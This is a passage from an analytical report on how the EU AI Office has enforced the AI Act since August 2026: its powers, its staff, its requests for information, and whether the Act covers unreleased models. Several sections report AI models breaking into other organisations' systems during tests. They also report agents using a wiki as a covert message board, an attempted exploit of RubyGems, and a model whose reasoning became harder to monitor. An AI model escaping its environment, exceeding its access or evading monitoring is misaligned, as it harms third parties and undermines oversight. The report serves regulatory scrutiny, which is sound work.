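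Most plausibly, California's law made the compliance documents public and the Code added to their contents, above all on manipulation. Competition, which neither law removed, explains Anthropic's retreat from the pause commitment. Meta provides a partial test of the Code's influence, because it is subject to the Californian law but never signed the Code. If Meta's frameworks came to treat manipulation as the signatories' do, the Code would appear to have had less influence, although Meta would still have to consider the AI Act itself.

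## Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office first used them three weeks later, when it sent several companies formal requests for information. By then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The Office's first cases therefore raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that is not yet on the market, which the Act does not make clear. By early December the Office had questioned both companies more than once, but the Commission had not announced a fine, a corrective order or a finding that either had broken the law.

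### What the Commission can demand

Only the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability or require the provider to withdraw or recall it. Lawfare's May outline, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranked these powers among the most far-reaching any government had claimed over advanced AI.

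*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026 sets out what the European Commission can ask for when it evaluates a model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, which should make it harder for the company to learn what the Commission tests for.

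With these powers, the AI Office can now check the results of a signatory's own tests, which the signatory submits in its Model Report, by repeating those tests on the same model.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether the expert has contracted with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Such ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A stricter rule might have left the Commission with few candidates, because the organisations that know how to run these tests often learned by working with developers.

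The Commission can act fastest through interim measures. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

A fine takes longer because the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file, though only the provider's outside lawyers and experts may read the most confidential documents. The Commission can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the provider's information turns out to be misleading, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly.

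### The staff

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July. Earlier in the year, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two figures for the unit may reflect different dates or ways of counting, but both are less than half of the 100 safety staff that campaigners and the Code's chairs had asked for in 2025.

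The chairs had expected the safety chapter to apply to between five and fifteen companies. A unit of 36 people could assign roughly two to seven to each company. Some of those companies release several models a year. That may be enough people to read documents and ask good follow-up questions, but it seems too few to run independent tests on every major release.

In June the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their subjects include systemic risk and evaluation methods. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission can appoint any of them to evaluate a model without a separate selection procedure. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

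The AI Office has also opened three channels for complaints and tips, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. One is for complaints about AI systems that the Office itself supervises, one is for companies that build on someone else's model, and one is for people who work with or for a model provider. Only the last accepts anonymous reports. It could be the most useful for safety frameworks, because an employee is far better placed than an official to notice that a company has skipped a test it promised.

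### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Some news aggregators give 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quoted Virkkunen on requests that had gone out that week.

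Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

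- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model.
- **Outside evaluation.** It asked how much access companies give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring.** It asked how companies keep track of what people do with a model after release.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen added in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

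A larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had either not published the compulsory summary of their training data or ignored earlier informal questions. Signing the Code would not have excused them from publishing the summary, which is a separate duty.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggests. The Office expected companies to have worked out whether their models fell under the rules, written their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with the duties its three chapters cover. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55.

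A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine, in Euractiv's account.

### What signing changes

Neither Virkkunen nor Mätzler describes a separate set of questions for signatories. The extra questions depend on whether a company has a model with systemic risk. Signing has more effect on how a company can answer than on what it is asked.

The Code has rules on all three safety subjects, so a signatory such as Google can refer the Office to the Framework and Model Reports it has already filed. But a signatory that used no outside evaluators must show that one of the Code's two exceptions applied.

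Meta did not sign the code, so it has to describe its measures from the beginning and argue that they are adequate. But it can still argue that Article 55 doesn't expressly require outside evaluation, an argument Google largely gave up by signing.

Virkkunen's remark about close contact suggests that a company that had talked openly with the Office for months might have avoided a formal request. This may be another advantage of signing, because signatories had more opportunity for such talks through their taskforce and the promised year of cooperation. Virkkunen did not say, however, that the companies she spared were signatories.

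### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models got into part of Hugging Face's systems, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In two earlier episodes that also became public, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board and, according to outside researchers, targeted the software registry RubyGems.

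Sources agree that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident under the Act's rules on serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch note that the company told both the public and the AI Office.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but would not say when it had arrived, according to a Reuters story relayed by TNW. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident, and linked to Euractiv's earlier story about Regnier's warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box". Both versions seem to go back to the same remarks. The report is not public, but Reuters is more likely to be right because it attributes the confirmation to a named official, while Euractiv mentions the wiki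 only in passing in an article about RubyGems.

The conflict affects what one would conclude about OpenAI. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly and reporting only the worst case. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, treats the filing as fact and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and a wiki full of agents' messages is hardly serious damage to property, so on this view OpenAI reported more than the Act required. It may have done so because it had just promised to disclose more and a narrow reading would have looked bad.

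Doubtful cases are easier to report because the Code's signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The same point appears in the Commission's reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems episode by 18 September. The Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but the public learned of it from independent security researchers, who said on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. If OpenAI's account is right, the company may have had no incident to report.

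The public record on Anthropic is less complete. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report.

The Code partly addresses cases like the wiki and RubyGems. Hennis points out that signatories must also take account of "near misses", a term absent from the Act, when they look for risks. The Code also suggests watching software repositories and public forums to see how a model behaves in use. A company that did this might have found both episodes itself, since one involved a wiki and the other a software registry. But this monitoring is only one of several methods a signatory may choose.

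### From September's warning to November's questions

The Commission's tone hardened in September. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. A recall would have little effect on a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, but recalling a product it sells would be a serious penalty.

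On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The experts were worried that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

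Euronews also reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these were part of the August batch or came later. On the day of the report, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same three subjects as the August requests, but she did not name the companies.

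In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

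The Office would not have needed to ask the first question if it had been confident that the incident reports were complete. Four months after the Hugging Face incident, it was still relying on the two companies to tell it how often their models had got out of control.

### Whether the Act covers an unreleased model

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one it had never released. If the Act doesn't apply to unreleased models, the Commission may have no power to penalise OpenAI for the incident.

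The Act's plainer wording supports the companies. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, which SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces, also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On a literal reading, a model in a test environment is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so Article 55 does not apply to it.

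Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during a test, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU. The Commission compares the model's escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

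The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place a model on the market, which normally means supplying it to someone. Impact on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition only determines which risks a provider must manage for models the Act already covers.

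Article 55 gives the Commission better arguments. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", release or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if a provider could ignore every risk until release. The duty to notify the Commission that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold can also begin before the model is finished.

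These provisions can be reconciled with the exemption. A company that intends to release a model must manage the risks of developing it and answer for them after release. This reading gives "development" a meaning without regulating every laboratory experiment, but it doesn't cover a model that the company never releases.

The Code supports the same reading. Its rules on acceptable risk and on tests during training apply before release, but Papadatos noted in 2025 that they do not apply to a model meant only for internal research. A broader commitment in the Code could not have extended the Act, because the Code is voluntary.

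The table sets out how strong the Commission's position would be in three situations.

| The model that escapes | The Commission's best argument | The company's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Article 55 applies in full | That it assessed and reduced the risk properly |
| In testing before a planned EU release | Article 55 covers risks from "development"; a signatory has promised to manage them | The exemption for testing lasts until release |
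| Internal, with no planned release | The escape affected the EU market | The Act applies only to models placed on the market |

The Hugging Face incident may fall into more than one row. Stan reports that two models were involved, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already available in the EU, the exemption would no longer clearly protect it, and the Commission could build a case on Sol's role without settling the question of the internal model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

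The Commission can also keep asking questions without winning the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in the EU and must protect those models and the infrastructure they run on. If an experimental model can break out of a company's test environment, the Office has good reason to ask whether the company's released models are any more secure. But if a fine or an order were based only on an unreleased model, the company would probably challenge it in court, and on the present wording it would have a good chance of winning.

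Legislators could close the gap by applying the duty to report incidents to any model that causes harm outside the laboratory, whether or not the company has released it. This would not affect ordinary research. They could have made this change in the amendments of July 2026, but they agreed on that text just before the Hugging Face incident showed that the change was needed.

### Companies' criteria and the Office's evidence

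Martino Lena argues that the AI Office "is enforcing against definitions it has little power over", because companies largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. This objection would apply even if the Act clearly covered every model.

Two recent decisions illustrate the argument. OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating the model's good behaviour as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that each decision may have been defensible, but objects that nothing obliged the companies to present them as choices that someone else could question.

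In November, the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others signed an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

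But the Office is in a much stronger position than any outsider was in 2024. It receives signatories' unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, and it can compel further answers and punish misleading ones. It has also shown that it doesn't just accept what companies send, having found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient. In November it asked about models that are harder to monitor, and so began to question the kind of decision OpenAI had made about Astra.

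Martino Lena's objection still holds for the hardest part of the Office's job, which is judging whether a company accepts too much risk. So far the Office has mostly asked about subjects on which the Code sets a minimum, such as security and outside evaluation. An official can check whether a company used independent evaluators without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Nothing public suggests that the Office has yet told a company that its risk tiers were too lenient or its safety margin too small. The Office would most need its own standard for those judgments, and the Code offers the least guidance on them.

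The open letter's objection is easier to meet, because the Commission already has the legal power to check companies' test results itself. But by early December it had announced no evaluation of any company's model. Documents alone won't be enough, because even a complete set of Model Reports covers only behaviour that the company has noticed and chosen to write down. The RubyGems episode, for example, became public through outside researchers.
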